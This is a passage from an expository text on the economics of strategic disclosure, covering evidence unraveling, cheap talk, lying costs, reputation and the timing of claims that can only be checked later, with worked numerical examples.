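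To get rejected professors to show their letters, he would have to promise them at least as much as he pays those who show nothing. But rejected professors are worth less than those who have no evidence, so if he paid them more, he could always bring one of the two salaries closer to what that group is worth by narrowing the gap. He therefore does best by paying both groups the same, and the best common salary is 50, which is what he pays without any promise.

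Hart and colleagues prove that this holds generally if:

- every type of sender wants the highest reward she can get;
- a sender can always show everything she has, and can pass for any type that holds only part of her evidence;
- whatever the receiver believes, one reward is best for him, and he does worse the further he moves from it in either direction;
- senders show everything when they lose nothing by it, and receivers who see evidence they did not expect assume that it is all the sender has.

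They call the last condition *truth-leaning*. They apply the theorem to the right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be free to draw adverse inferences when a defendant refuses to give information. This conclusion depends on courts caring only about matching the punishment to the crime.

A dean who wants to pay professors what they are worth can sometimes do better by committing to salaries in advance. Suppose half the professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have a rejection letter and are worth 30. The rejected professors want a salary close to 50 because higher pay brings duties they dislike. Without a promise, they hide their letters and the dean pays everyone 45, which is wrong by 15 each time. If he promises 30 for a rejection letter and 70 for silence, rejected professors are equally happy with either, since both are 20 away from 50, and can show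 the letter. He then pays them correctly and is wrong by 10 for the others. The promise has to be binding, because once he knows that the silent professors are worth 60, he would rather pay them 60.

People may also dislike hiding things. The consultancy Bates White summarises an experiment in which commitment did change outcomes. It attributes this to lying aversion: some people will share bad evidence even if this lowers their reward, and a receiver can benefit from that by committing to a suitable reward scheme.

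Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives an example in which the sender is one of 1,000 numbered types and the receiver, who cares only about being exactly right, has to guess the number. Type 1,000 is twice as likely as any other and has no evidence, while every other type can prove its number. Every type wants the guess to be as high as possible. Without commitment, the receiver guesses 1,000 after silence, so nobody shows evidence and he is right 2 times in 1,001. If he commits to guessing zero after silence, every type with evidence shows it and he is right 999 times in 1,001.

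The promise would instead make the receiver worse off if his loss were the square of his error. His average loss would be about 1,998 with the promise and about 1,835 without it, because the promise would lead him to make such a large error about type 1,000.

Without truth-leaning, the dean may ignore good evidence. If a few professors hold both an acceptance and a rejection, he could believe that anyone who shows an acceptance is hiding a rejection. He would then pay everyone 60, no professor would show anything, and he would never discover his mistake. In *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, Gieczewski and Titova (2026) give a separate argument for the truth-leaning outcome by showing that it survives even if groups of sender types can announce a joint change of strategy.

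Rules that limit what a sender can submit can also make the outcome depend on what the receiver expects. Suppose three types of applicant are equally common. Those worth 0 have letter A, those worth 2 have letter B, and those worth 4 have both, but the form requires exactly one letter. If the employer expects the best applicants to send B, he pays 3 for B and nothing for A, so they send B. If he expects them to send A, he pays 2 for either letter, and they have no reason to switch. His average squared error in judging applicants' worth is four times as large in the second case. He could prevent that outcome by promising in advance to pay 3 for letter B.

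The receiver may also have few options. If a buyer can only accept or refuse, good sellers may not mind being grouped with worse ones, as Titova and Zhang (2025) note in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. Suppose products are worth between 0 and 100 and the price is fixed at 60. If every seller whose product is worth more than 20 proves only that it is worth "at least 20", the average value of these products is 60 and the buyer is willing to buy. Sellers with products worth more than 60 gain nothing by proving more, so those with products worth between 20 and 60 make sales that an informed buyer would refuse. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium here if buyers interpret vague statements as sceptically as Grossman assumed.

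### Evidence that passes through many hands

Antić and Pei (2026), in *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, study evidence that people inherit and pass on. In one interpretation, parents want their children to believe that hard work pays, because children who believe it study more. Whether hard work actually pays never changes. Each person observes one new piece of evidence and, with probability δ, also receives the evidence his parent chose to pass on. Otherwise, the parent's evidence is lost. Nobody can fabricate evidence, but a child cannot tell how much his parent left out.

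In Dye's model, a sender who is more likely to have evidence discloses more of what she finds. Antić and Pei find the opposite, with parents withholding all but the most favourable kind of story as δ approaches one.

To see why, suppose a family's experiences are listed in order. Parents pass on the good stories and hide the runs of bad ones between them. A run may be empty, but it is likely to be longer if hard work is not rewarded. Each extra good story a child hears is therefore evidence of another gap where bad stories may be missing. Dye's model has no such gaps, because a sender who discloses has nothing left to hide.

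Suppose the stories are distributed as follows:

| Story | Probability if hard work pays | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 30% | 10% |
| Good | 40% | 30% |
| Poor | 30% | 60% |

By itself, a good story multiplies the odds that hard work pays by 4/3. If parents pass on excellent and good stories, each additional gap multiplies the odds by

(1 − 0.6δ) / (1 − 0.3δ).

At δ = 0.5, the gap multiplies the odds by 0.82. A good story still raises the odds by about 10% overall, so parents tell it. At δ = 0.9, the gap multiplies the odds by 0.63 and a good story lowers them by 16% overall, so parents leave it out. Parents stop telling good stories once δ exceeds 2/3. An excellent story triples the odds, which outweighs the gap at any δ below one.

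As δ rises, parents become more selective, but children can still learn more. Antić and Pei prove that this happens if parents apply the same standard to every story and that standard is the most informative one that equilibrium allows. Children then hear fewer kinds of story, but the excellent ones are more likely to survive.

The main result depends on how children interpret stories they did not expect to hear. The model has other equilibria, including some in which parents tell good stories but hide excellent ones, because a child would take an excellent story as a sign that his parent was hiding many poor ones. Antić and Pei rule these out by assuming either that replacing a worse story with a better one always raises the child's belief, or that parents tell every story above some cutoff. When δ is high, these assumptions conflict with truth-leaning. A child who took an unexpected good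 story at face value would become more optimistic, so his parent would tell it. Antić and Pei note that Gao, who assumes truth-leaning, finds that senders sometimes disclose bad evidence to imitate the mix of results that a better state would produce.

The finding for parents who use a cutoff also holds for a single sender with an unknown number of results, provided that her chance of having another result is the same however many she already has. An observer who sees only outstanding results should therefore not conclude that the sender had few to choose from.

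### Getting the missing results back

One remedy is to make senders register each test publicly before they run it. The receiver then knows which results should exist. If he is also sure that the sender has them, unraveling applies to each one separately and she gains nothing by hiding a failure. In the example with ten projects, the chance that an unmentioned project succeeded would fall from one in six to zero. But if the sender can plausibly claim that a test is unfinished, she can again hide a failure by staying silent, so a register works better with a deadline for results. She can also run private trials first and register only the tests she expects to pass.

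Receivers can discourage this by promising to ignore unregistered tests. The promise must be binding, because receivers will still be tempted to give some weight to an impressive unregistered result. Such a promise can be useful despite the theorem of Hart and colleagues. As Preusser observes about this literature, the theorem takes the distribution of sender types as given, whereas a register is meant to change which tests senders run.

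A sender could instead publish only her best score and the number of tests behind it. If she can prove the number, unraveling applies to it too, starting with the sellers who ran only one test. Without proof, everyone would claim to have run one. The number is hard to prove because she must show that no other tests exist. Knowing the number can also mislead buyers if the tests overlap. If half of the noise variance is common to all ten tests, perhaps because they use the same sample, the best score overstates quality by only 1.09 standard deviations on average, and a buyer who subtracts 1.54, the correction for ten independent tests, will undervalue the product.

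An opponent who holds the missing evidence can help even an unsophisticated receiver. Suppose a rival firm wants investors to think badly of the ten projects and has an 80% chance of being able to prove each failure. The manager shows the successes she knows of and the rival shows the failures it knows of, leaving an average of two projects unmentioned instead of six. Each of those two has an even chance of success, so an investor who naively assumes that nobody knows their outcomes will judge their odds correctly. If the rival can prove only one failure in five, an unmentioned project has a 20% chance of success, only slightly higher than the one in six without a rival.

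Competition does not help in the same way if each sender can prove things only about herself. Lipman describes a dean with one job opening and several departments competing for it. Each department has private evidence about its own candidate. In equilibrium, each discloses exactly what it would if the dean were judging its candidate alone. If candidates are worth between 0 and 100 and a department has evidence half of the time, it hides evidence that its candidate is worth less than 41.4, no matter how many departments compete.

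## Theory: statements about oneself that nobody can check

A job applicant can show an employer her grades, but she can only tell him that she would enjoy a demanding post. Timestamps and test registers do not help him verify that claim, because there is no document to check. Her statement is cheap talk, and what he can learn from it depends on what she wants him to believe.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an applicant called Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer thinks both equally likely, and has a demanding job that suits high ability and an easy one that suits low ability. If Sally would be bored in a job too easy for her and stressed in one too demanding, she has no reason to lie, so she tells him her ability and he believes her. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, he learns nothing from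 what she says.

### When every sender wants the same belief

Suppose every type of sender wants the receiver's estimate of her to be as high as possible, and any type can send any message. If two messages led to different estimates, everyone sending the less favorable one would switch to the other. In equilibrium, all the messages that senders use must therefore lead to the same estimate. Because the receiver's estimates must average to his initial one, this estimate must equal his initial one. Smith gives essentially this argument in *Cheap Talk*, another lecture from his Stanford course.

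With certificates, the same wish to look good made every seller reveal everything, because a good seller could show a certificate that a bad one could not. Without certificates, a bad sender can say anything a good one can. Silence is also a message that anyone can send, so the receiver has no reason to assume the worst about it. The proof also covers dates. If a sender can speak on Monday or Friday and loses nothing either way, "I am good" on Monday and "I am good" on Friday are two messages available to every type.

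The proof leaves one gap, because messages can still differ in ways that do not matter to the sender. In an example of Smith's, adapted to values between 0 and 100, sellers whose product is worth less than 25 or more than 75 say "tea" and the rest say "coffee". The buyer's estimate is 50 after either message, so no seller gains by switching, but the buyer still learns whether the value is extreme or near the middle.

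Cheap talk can also fail when nobody has a reason to lie. If the employer ignores whatever Sally says, she may as well talk at random, and if she talks at random, he is right to ignore her. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd when the two sides share a language and have no conflict. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

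Informative equilibria can be just as odd. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing, and she will earn more as a manager if the employer does not find out which before hiring her. There is an equilibrium in which she tells him anyway, but only if he interprets every possible remark, including "I refuse to tell you", as naming one of the two tasks.

### When interests partly agree

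Most senders are somewhere between these extremes. Sally may want more pay than her ability justifies, but not a job she cannot handle. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this partial conflict. In the standard version, the sender's type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants his estimate to match the sender's type, while the sender wants that estimate to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, the bias b. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the one they want, and both know b.

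Suppose the bias is 0.05. If the employer took Sally's figure literally, she would add 0.05 to it. If he subtracted 0.05, she would add 0.10, and so on, so exact figures cannot be credible. Vague messages can be credible, because the only exaggerations available may then be too large to tempt her.

| What Sally says | Her ability | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | below 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middling" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
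| "High" | above 0.467 | 0.733 |

If Sally's ability is 0.10, she would like him to believe it is 0.15. If she says "low", he estimates 0.067, which is 0.083 below what she wants. If she says "middling", he estimates 0.300, which is 0.15 above it, so she says "low". At a cut-off she must be indifferent between two messages. One cut-off is an ability of 0.133, where she would like an estimate of 0.183, halfway between 0.067 and 0.300.

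This indifference makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2 here. Four intervals would have a total length of more than 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which does not fit between 0 and 1, so she can use at most three messages. Three messages still reduce the employer's variance by about 81%, from 0.083 to 0.016.

In general, N messages are possible only if 2b × N(N−1) is less than 1. A larger bias means fewer messages and less information:

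| Bias | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The intervals are narrowest at the bottom, so a sender who wants to look good gives more precise information when the news is bad. At a bias of 0.20, she can credibly say only whether she is in the bottom tenth.

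Her bias gains her nothing on average, since the employer's estimates still average 0.5. At a bias of 0.05, her average squared loss is 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if she could commit to telling the truth. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages before the sender learns her type. However, the table gives upper limits, because equilibria with fewer messages also exist, including babbling. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but they corrected the proof and the theorem still holds.

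People in laboratory experiments often reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) found the same for language models acting as sender.

Talk can remain informative under a larger bias if the receiver has few options. Suppose the receiver can only accept or refuse, and wants to accept types above 0.5. A sender with a bias of 0.3 wants him to accept types above 0.2. If she recommends exactly those, their average is 0.6, so he does best to follow her advice. He also learns whether the type is below 0.2, whereas he would learn nothing at this bias if he could choose any estimate. But he accepts 80% of the time, compared with 50% if he knew the truth. Smith notes that a sender can tilt the receiver's decisions in her favor when his options are limited, but not when he can adjust freely.

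Having two audiences can also create partial agreement. Smith describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which a manager wants investors to think demand is high and a competitor to think it is low. Private statements would be uninformative, because she would always overstate demand to investors and understate it to the competitor. A public statement can be informative, because a claim of high demand impresses investors but also encourages the competitor to produce more.

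### Comparing one quality with another

A sender whose aims do not depend on the truth can still be informative if she has more than one quality to talk about. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, consider a seller with several products. Suppose she has two, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and does not care which one she sells. If she says the first is better, the buyer's estimate of it rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and his estimate of the second falls to 0.33. She would gain nothing by naming the worse product, so he can believe her.

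The same approach works if she cares about one quality more than another, provided the receiver knows by how much. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example is a news network that wants its audience to think two political scandals are serious, but cares four times as much about the first. If viewers believed a plain statement about which is worse, the network would always name the first. Viewers can correct for this by assuming that the network emphasizes the second scandal whenever s₂ − 0.5 is greater than about 0.36 × (s₁ − 0.5), where s₁ and s₂ are the seriousness of the first and second scandals.

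| The network plays up | Estimate of the first scandal | Estimate of the second scandal |
|---|---|---|
| the first scandal | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| the second scandal | 0.44 | 0.74 |

Playing up the network's favorite scandal barely raises the audience's estimate of that scandal, while playing up the other scandal raises the audience's estimate of it a lot. Because the first estimate counts four times as much for the network as the second, both messages are worth the same to the network and it has no reason to mislead.

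Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some informative comparison is always possible when the sender's aims are known and do not depend on the truth. If the sender values each quality at a constant rate, she can reveal almost everything about N qualities except one combination of them, the weighted total she wants to raise. An applicant can therefore credibly say that she is better at analysis than at managing people, but not that she is good overall. The result still holds if there is a small chance that the receiver is wrong about the sender's priorities.

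Comparisons can help the sender too. If a buyer's alternative is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, naming the better of two products raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 67%, and naming the best of ten raises it to 91%. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) show in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that such a seller cannot do better than this with cheap talk. She cannot credibly say how good her best product is, because every seller would claim the highest quality.

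Lipnowski and Ravid show more generally that a sender becomes credible by making the messages she likes best less informative. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 75% sure it is the good one. The think tank gets 2 if he passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. If he always followed its advice, it would always recommend the second.

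Instead, the think tank recommends the second reform, its favorite, whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is not. After this recommendation, the lawmaker is exactly 75% sure that the reform is good and passes it half the time, so the think tank gets 1 on average. The think tank also gets 1 when it recommends the first reform, because the lawmaker is then certain that the reform is good and always passes it.

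If the think tank could commit to this rule in advance, the lawmaker could pass the second reform every time it was recommended, and the think tank's average payoff would rise from 1 to about 1.67. Babbling is also an equilibrium in this example, and would give the think tank a payoff of zero. But Gieczewski and Titova find that their test for joint changes of strategy leaves the sender's best cheap-talk payoff as the only prediction.

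### When lying has a cost

A sender may also hesitate to lie because she risks a penalty in an audit, would have to spend time falsifying accounts, or dislikes lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a disutility from lying to the Sobel and Crawford model and assumes that it rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie.

In a simple version, a seller's product is worth between 0 and 1, she wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, and overstating the value by x costs her 5x². Most sellers then overstate by about 0.1, but this deceives nobody, because the buyer subtracts 0.1 from the claim. A seller whose product is worth 0.5 claims 0.6. Claiming 0.5 would save her the 0.05 cost of lying but lower the buyer's estimate from 0.5 to 0.4.

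Claims cannot go above 1, so sellers with the best products have little room to exaggerate. In this version, everyone with a product worth more than about 0.84 claims 1, and the buyer cannot tell them apart. He still loses less than 1% of the information. But if lying cost a tenth as much, even a seller with a worthless product would do at least as well by claiming 1 as by telling the truth. Every seller would then claim 1, and the buyer would learn nothing.

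Kartik finds that the same pattern holds in general. Low types reveal themselves through inflated claims that the receiver can correct, while high types bunch at the highest claims. Senders come closer to the plain truth as the cost of lying grows, and more of them make the same extreme claims as it shrinks. If senders can also freely stay silent or be vague, and the conflict of interest is large, the outcome in his model ranges from babbling, when the lying cost is near zero, to full unraveling, when it is prohibitive. Receivers who believe everything they hear have a similar effect to a lying cost, because a sender who wants only a moderately higher estimate would not want them to take a large exaggeration at face value.

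### Honest senders and statements against interest

Some people may tell the truth regardless of what they gain. Suppose half of all senders are good, 30% of senders of either type are always honest, and the rest always claim to be good. Every good sender then makes the claim, as do 70% of the bad ones. The receiver's belief after the claim is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.59.

The claim raises his belief that the sender is good only from 50% to 59%. An admission of being bad can only come from an honest bad sender, so he believes it completely. His error rate falls from 50% to 35%, entirely because of the 15% of senders who admit to being bad. For the claim to raise his belief to 90%, about 89% of senders would have to be honest.

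Statements against interest carry more weight because dishonest senders choose the message that benefits them, so only honest senders send the other one. Senders who claim to be good are also less likely to be of the honest kind, at 18% compared with 30% of all senders.

The argument fails if senders gain by admitting a fault. Suppose receivers praise candor or treat those who confess leniently, and a fifth of the dishonest senders, good and bad alike, therefore say they are bad. A sender who admits to being bad then has a 24% chance of being good. If the reward is large enough for all the dishonest senders to say they are bad, an admission lowers the receiver's belief that the sender is good only from 50% to 41%. Claiming to be good is then against the sender's interest, so the receiver can believe that claim completely.

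Rewarding an admission does not make it less credible if only senders with something to admit want the reward. When Sally prefers the undemanding job only if her ability is low, the employer can offer her that job in return for admitting low ability and still believe her. Anyone who rewards admissions therefore has to ask whether senders with nothing to admit would also want the reward.

Conceding one point can also serve the sender's wider interest. Chakraborty and Harbaugh describe a defense attorney who admits that his client behaved badly in one respect so that some jurors will believe him about another. The concession may well be true, but it does not show that he is impartial. A receiver therefore has to consider everything the sender stands to gain, including the trust an admission might earn.

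### When reputation helps and when it backfires

Trust matters more when the two sides will deal with each other again. Sobel (1985) modeled this, and Bénabou and Laroque (1992) extended his model to advisers with imperfect information. The receiver does not know whether his adviser is a friend who always tells the truth or an enemy with conflicting interests. According to Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), the enemy in these models sometimes tells the truth to build her reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

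Suppose an enemy expects to gain 40 from future dealings as long as the receiver trusts her, and one lie would end that trust. She tells the truth unless a lie would gain her more than 40. A long record of honesty about small matters is therefore weak evidence that she will be honest about a large one. She also loses this reason to be honest when both sides know they are dealing with each other for the last time.

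This kind of reputation depends on the receiver learning afterwards whether the advice was right. If he can never find out, as with many statements about motives, he can judge the sender only by the kind of thing she says. Morris shows that this can lead even a well-meaning adviser to withhold the truth.

One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favors better relations with Cuba but is not soft on communism. Suppose her judgment is right 80% of the time, and a politician thinks she is equally likely to be well-meaning or to be biased and always recommend better relations. If she recommends them, his estimate of the probability that they are a good idea rises from 50% to 60%. If she recommends against them, it falls to 20%, because only a well-meaning analyst would do that.

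| Her recommendation | What he later finds out | His belief that she is well-meaning |
|---|---|---|
| For better relations | She was right | 44% |
| For better relations | She was wrong | 17% |
| Against better relations | Either | 100% |

Recommending better relations damages the analyst's reputation even if she turns out to be right, because biased analysts always make that recommendation and well-meaning ones only sometimes do. Even if she cares only about good policy, she wants the politician to listen to her next time, so she has a reason to recommend against better relations when she favors them.

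In this example, she would misreport only if the next decision mattered about 12 times as much as the current one. One more consultation would rarely be that important, but many years of future advice might be. Morris proves that if reputation matters enough to her, no informative equilibrium exists. As well-meaning analysts avoid the suspicious recommendation, it becomes a stronger sign of bias, so biased analysts start avoiding it too. The politician then learns nothing about Cuba or about the analyst.

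The decision maker might still be better off paying attention to advisers' reputations. Doing so restrains biased advisers and helps him identify them, and Morris shows that either benefit can outweigh the lost honesty of well-meaning advisers.

Reputation can also have the opposite effect. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that unbiased experts sometimes take an unpopular position to improve their reputation. A receiver therefore cannot assume that a speaker had nothing to gain from expressing an unwelcome opinion.

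### Talking more than once

Repeated talk can reveal more than a single message even if the facts never change and the sender is never caught lying. In *Dynamic strategic information transmission*, Golosov, Skreta and colleagues (2014) study a sender who speaks in each of a limited number of periods and a receiver who acts each time. In the single-message model, any positive bias rules out full revelation, but Golosov and colleagues prove that full revelation can be possible over several rounds, although it happens gradually.

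Their sender's first message groups her type with types far from it, rather than giving a rough range that later messages narrow. For example, she might say that her type is either 0.2 or 0.8. If her bias is 0.05 and her type is 0.2, she would like the receiver to believe 0.25. Claiming to be 0.8 would overshoot that by 0.55, while admitting to 0.2 would fall short by only 0.05, so she tells him the truth in the next round. With two possible types, this works whenever they are more than twice the bias apart.

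The sender may not choose the right group in the first round, since at 0.2 she would rather join a group containing 0.25 and 0.85. The receiver solves this by choosing early actions that make the truthful group attractive to her. These may not be the actions he would choose if he cared only about the current period, but Golosov and colleagues explain that the sender will keep revealing information only if he takes them. If she can only name ever narrower ranges, full revelation remains impossible however long they talk.

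How long each side stays in the relationship also matters. Lipnowski and Ravid mention a result by Best and Quigley for a sender who stays while her receivers keep changing, so no receiver can reward or punish her later. Such a sender can credibly reveal only which group of types she belongs to.

In Golosov and colleagues' equilibrium, an early vague answer is a step toward the truth, and a sender who stops talking may be responding to what the receiver did. To interpret her silence, an outsider would need to know how the receiver acted on her earlier messages.

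## Theory: claims that only time can test

Many claims can't be checked when they are made but can be checked later. In September 2004, less than two months before the US presidential election, CBS broadcast four documents that purported to show that George W. Bush had disobeyed orders in the Air National Guard. Twelve days later, CBS reported that its source had lied. If the source had waited until just before the election, voters might not have learned this in time, but they would also have had more reason to doubt documents that appeared so late. A 2016 draft of *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) uses this case.

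### Credibility against scrutiny

In their model, a sender is either good or bad. For example, an opposition party might have a true accusation against the president, which makes it a good sender, or a false one, which makes it bad. The accusation reaches the sender at a random time that the receiver cannot observe. The sender cannot prove the accusation, but can release it at once, later or never. Its release starts a period of *scrutiny*, in which the receiver gradually learns whether it is true. The sender wants the receiver to be as confident as possible that the sender is good at a fixed deadline, such as election day.

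Suppose the receiver thinks a newly released claim is 50% likely to be true. Scrutiny never discredits a true claim, but it exposes 63% of false ones by the deadline. If the claim survives, his belief rises to 73%. His final belief is therefore 73% for a good sender and averages 27% for a bad one, whose claim has only a 37% chance of surviving. If the claim had come out at the deadline, his belief would have been 50% for both. Scrutiny helps good senders and hurts bad ones, but both benefit from a higher belief at the moment of release.

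Because of this difference, a bad sender will speak early, and accept the additional scrutiny, only if the receiver finds early claims more credible. In that case, a good sender benefits from both the credibility and the scrutiny. So whenever a bad sender is willing to release a claim now instead of later, a good sender strictly prefers to release it now.

In equilibrium, bad senders release claims later than good ones, and some never do. They cannot all stay silent, because the receiver would then believe every claim completely, and a bad sender could gain by releasing one shortly before the deadline. They also cannot release claims at the same pace as good senders, because the date would then add nothing to a claim's credibility, and each bad sender would prefer to wait and avoid scrutiny. The receiver's belief in a claim falls with its release date at exactly the rate that makes a bad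 sender indifferent between releasing a claim and staying silent.

The model has other equilibria. For example, if the receiver treats any claim as proof that the sender is bad, no sender releases one. Gratton and colleagues exclude such cases with a standard refinement called *divinity*, which requires the receiver to attribute an unexpected release to the type of sender who would gain from it under the widest range of beliefs. In this model, that is the good sender, because she also benefits from scrutiny. The receiver would then believe the claim, so good senders would not hold back. In the remaining equilibrium, they release their claims as soon as they get them.

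### A worked example

Suppose the deadline is at time 1 and half of all senders are good. Claims reach senders at a rate of 1, so 63% of senders have one by the deadline. Scrutiny exposes false claims at a rate of 2 and never exposes true ones. A false claim released at time t therefore survives to the deadline with probability e^(−2(1−t)).

Write α for the arrival rate, λ for the exposure rate, π for the initial belief and T for the deadline. If π is high enough (above 0.18 with these rates), Gratton and colleagues' formula for the receiver's final belief about a sender who has said nothing is

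m = [((α + λ)(1 − π)/(λπ)) × e^(αT) + 1]^(−λ/(α + λ)).

Here this is (1.5e + 1)^(−2/3), or 0.339. A bad sender can always get 0.339 by staying silent, so she releases a claim only if she expects at least as much from it. At time 0.25, a false claim has only a 22% chance of surviving. Releasing it then is a mistake even if the receiver would believe it completely. The earliest date at which she is willing to speak is when the chance of survival reaches 0.339:

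1 − ½ ln(1/0.339) = 0.458.

Before then, only good senders release claims, and the receiver is certain that those claims are true. From then on, his belief when a claim appears is

m / (1 − m(e^(λ(T−t)) − 1)).

| Time of release | Belief on release | Chance that a false claim survives | Final belief if it survives | Bad sender's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 22% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.46 | 1.00 | 34% | 1.00 | 0.34 |
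| 0.60 | 0.58 | 45% | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 61% | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 | 82% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| At the deadline, or never | 0.34 | 100% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The last column confirms that a bad sender is indifferent between all dates from 0.46 on. A good sender's claim always survives, so she gets the amount in the fourth column and loses by waiting past 0.46. She would get 1.00 at any earlier date, so before 0.46 she gains nothing by speaking sooner.

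Overall, 63% of good senders release a claim, which is every good sender who receives one in time, but only 28% of bad senders do. The silent senders are therefore the remaining 37% of good senders and 72% of bad senders. Good senders make up 0.37/(0.37 + 0.72) = 0.34 of this silent group, which matches the formula.

Claims are most frequent early on, when good senders release theirs, and again at about time 0.86, when many of the new claims are false. Just before the deadline, false claims are nearly twice as common as true ones. Claims released at about time 0.66 are the most likely to be exposed before the deadline, with a 24% chance. Earlier claims are exposed less often because more of them are true. Later claims leave too little time for scrutiny, so a low rate of exposure among last-minute claims is not evidence that they are honest.

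Scrutiny informs the receiver mostly by deterring bad senders. Out of 100 bad senders, 28 release a claim, and scrutiny catches only nine of those. By the deadline, the receiver has eliminated about 32% of his initial variance. He would have eliminated 26% from the release dates and silences alone, without using anything scrutiny turned up. The dates are informative only because bad senders expect scrutiny, and without it the claims would be cheap talk.

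### What makes bad senders wait longer

Doubling the rate of exposure to 4 makes bad senders wait until 0.70, and only 16% of them ever speak. Doubling the arrival rate to 2 has the opposite effect. Most good senders then have something to release, so silence looks worse and 60% of bad senders speak, starting at 0.31.

The receiver's initial belief also affects how many senders release a claim. If he thinks only 10% of senders are good, bad senders have little to lose, and 56% of them release a claim. If he thinks 90% are good, bad senders lose little by staying silent, and only 6% release one. Overall, 57% of senders release a claim in the first case and 58% in the second, compared with 46% when he thinks half are good. A large number of accusations may therefore mean that many of them are true, or that the accusers have little chance of winning without making one.

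More than a third of the world's countries restrict campaigning for a day or more before an election, and Gratton and colleagues suggest that their model could help evaluate such laws. Suppose a law in the example bans new claims after time 0.75 but lets scrutiny of earlier ones continue. The share of bad senders who ever release a claim falls from 28% to 10%, but the share of good senders who do so also falls, from 63% to 53%, because some true claims arrive too late. Removing false claims helps the receiver little because he was already discounting them, and he ends up slightly worse informed, eliminating 31% of his initial variance instead of 32%.

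### Where the result fails

The example assumes that the sender's payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's belief. A bad sender who likes risk may prefer early scrutiny. Suppose she gets nothing unless the final belief is at least 90%. Given the beliefs in the table, she gets nothing from silence or from a claim at time 0.75, which leaves the belief at 56% even if the claim survives. Releasing the claim at time 0.5 gives her a 37% chance of a final belief of 92%, so she prefers the earlier release. A very cautious good sender may instead wait if scrutiny sometimes produces misleading evidence against true claims. Gratton and colleagues show that their main result holds as long as bad senders are not too fond of risk and good senders are not too averse to it. In the example, the good sender's attitude to risk does not matter, because scrutiny never produces evidence against her.

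Elections often have only two outcomes, which changes the incentives again. If voters will reject the president whenever they are more than 40% sure that he is unfit, and they start at 50%, his opponents are already winning. In one equilibrium, nobody releases anything and voters learn nothing from silence. For win-or-lose payoffs in general, Gratton and colleagues prove only that bad senders never prefer an earlier date when good ones do not, and even this result requires that later release always leave the receiver with less useful information.

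The other exception arises when bad senders receive their claims much later than good ones. The result holds if bad senders get their claims first, as they might if fabricating a scandal takes less time than discovering a real one, because they can hold them back. It also holds if they get them somewhat later. In the example, claims could reach bad senders at a third of the rate at which they reach good ones without changing anything, since most bad senders stay silent anyway. With a much longer delay, bad senders still speak later on average, but some do so only because they had nothing to release before. A late date is still a bad sign, but it no longer shows that the sender was stalling. An analyst who sees only release dates cannot separate the two explanations, a limitation that Gratton and colleagues acknowledge in their own data on share offerings.

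Making the deadline random, or making the sender unsure whether her claim is true, makes little difference. If senders differ in confidence, there is an equilibrium in which each waits until at least a certain date to speak, and that date is earlier for more confident senders.

### Why lateness counts against the sender

In Guttman and colleagues' model, investors can check a published figure immediately, and they view a late disclosure more favorably because the manager is less likely to be hiding another figure. When only time can test a claim, the receiver is unsure about the claim itself. A late release then leaves less time to test it, without reassuring him about anything else.

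Even so, a late claim is better for the sender's image than continued silence. At time 0.75, the receiver's belief about a silent sender is 0.35, and it rises to 0.43 if she speaks. A fall in a candidate's rating after a late accusation doesn't show that voters took it at face value, since they may have discounted it heavily and still changed their views slightly.

The discount depends on voters not knowing when the sender got the claim. If a leak revealed that the sender had received a claim at 0.2 but released it at 0.75, voters could conclude that it was false, because a good sender would have released it by 0.46. This may be why people argue so much about when a source first had its material. Six days before Russia's presidential election in March 2012, the state-controlled Channel One reported a plot to assassinate Vladimir Putin. It said it had known for ten days but did not explain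 the delay, and commentators doubted the story. In October 2016, eleven days before the US election, FBI director James Comey told Congress that his agency was examining new emails connected with Hillary Clinton. He wrote that he had learned of the material only the day before, but critics claimed the FBI had had it for weeks.

The model may overstate how damaging a ten-day delay is. In the model, a good sender has no reason to wait, but a real broadcaster might spend ten days checking the story. The model also does not account for such a check making the claim more credible.

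### Choosing when scrutiny ends

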